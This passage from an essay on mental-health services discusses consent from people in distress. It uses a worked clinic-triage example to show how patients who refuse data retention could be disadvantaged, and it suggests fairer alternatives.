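### Consent from people in distress

Many of these rules depend on consent, which is hardest to give properly when a company most wants it. Someone who opens an app at three in the morning because they can't stop crying will accept almost any terms to get to the next screen. Companies may later rely on that agreement. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the user had accepted terms that mentioned disclosure to third parties.

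A service can help first and ask about the record later, when the person is calmer. It can ask separately about keeping reports, sharing them and using them to train software, since someone may agree to the first but not the others. It should ask again after a few weeks, because by then the person knows what they have been reporting. People whose illness comes and goes can decide in advance. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder might agree while she is well that if she loses a night's sleep, the service may call her sister but not her employer.

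People also need a real option to refuse consent. Under the GDPR, consent isn't free if refusing it brings a disadvantage, and ranking patients by change can unintentionally create one. Suppose a clinic uses the priority formula from earlier with a = 1 and b = 2. Ada and Ben both report 5 today. Her priority is 2 + 2 × 3, or 8, and his is 6 + 2 × (−1), or 4. Noor also reports 5 but has refused to let the clinic keep her reports. If the software enters zero for both terms because she has no history, her priority is 0 and she never gets a call.

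The clinic doesn't know how much Noor's score has changed, and it shouldn't treat the change as zero. It could instead give her the average priority of recorded patients who report the same score today. If Ada and Ben were the only such patients, her priority would be 6. The clinic can also ask Noor what is usual for her and use the answer once without storing it. Even then, no one will notice a slow decline that she doesn't notice herself, and the clinic should tell her so.

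The average is a fair guess only if people who refuse resemble people who agree, and they may not. Some refuse because they value their privacy, but others, such as the mother who fears losing her children, refuse because they have more distress to hide. The clinic shouldn't treat refusal as a sign of distress, since that would be another way of punishing people for refusing. It can check for unfairness without knowing why anyone refused, by comparing how often people with and without a stored history get help after reporting the same score.
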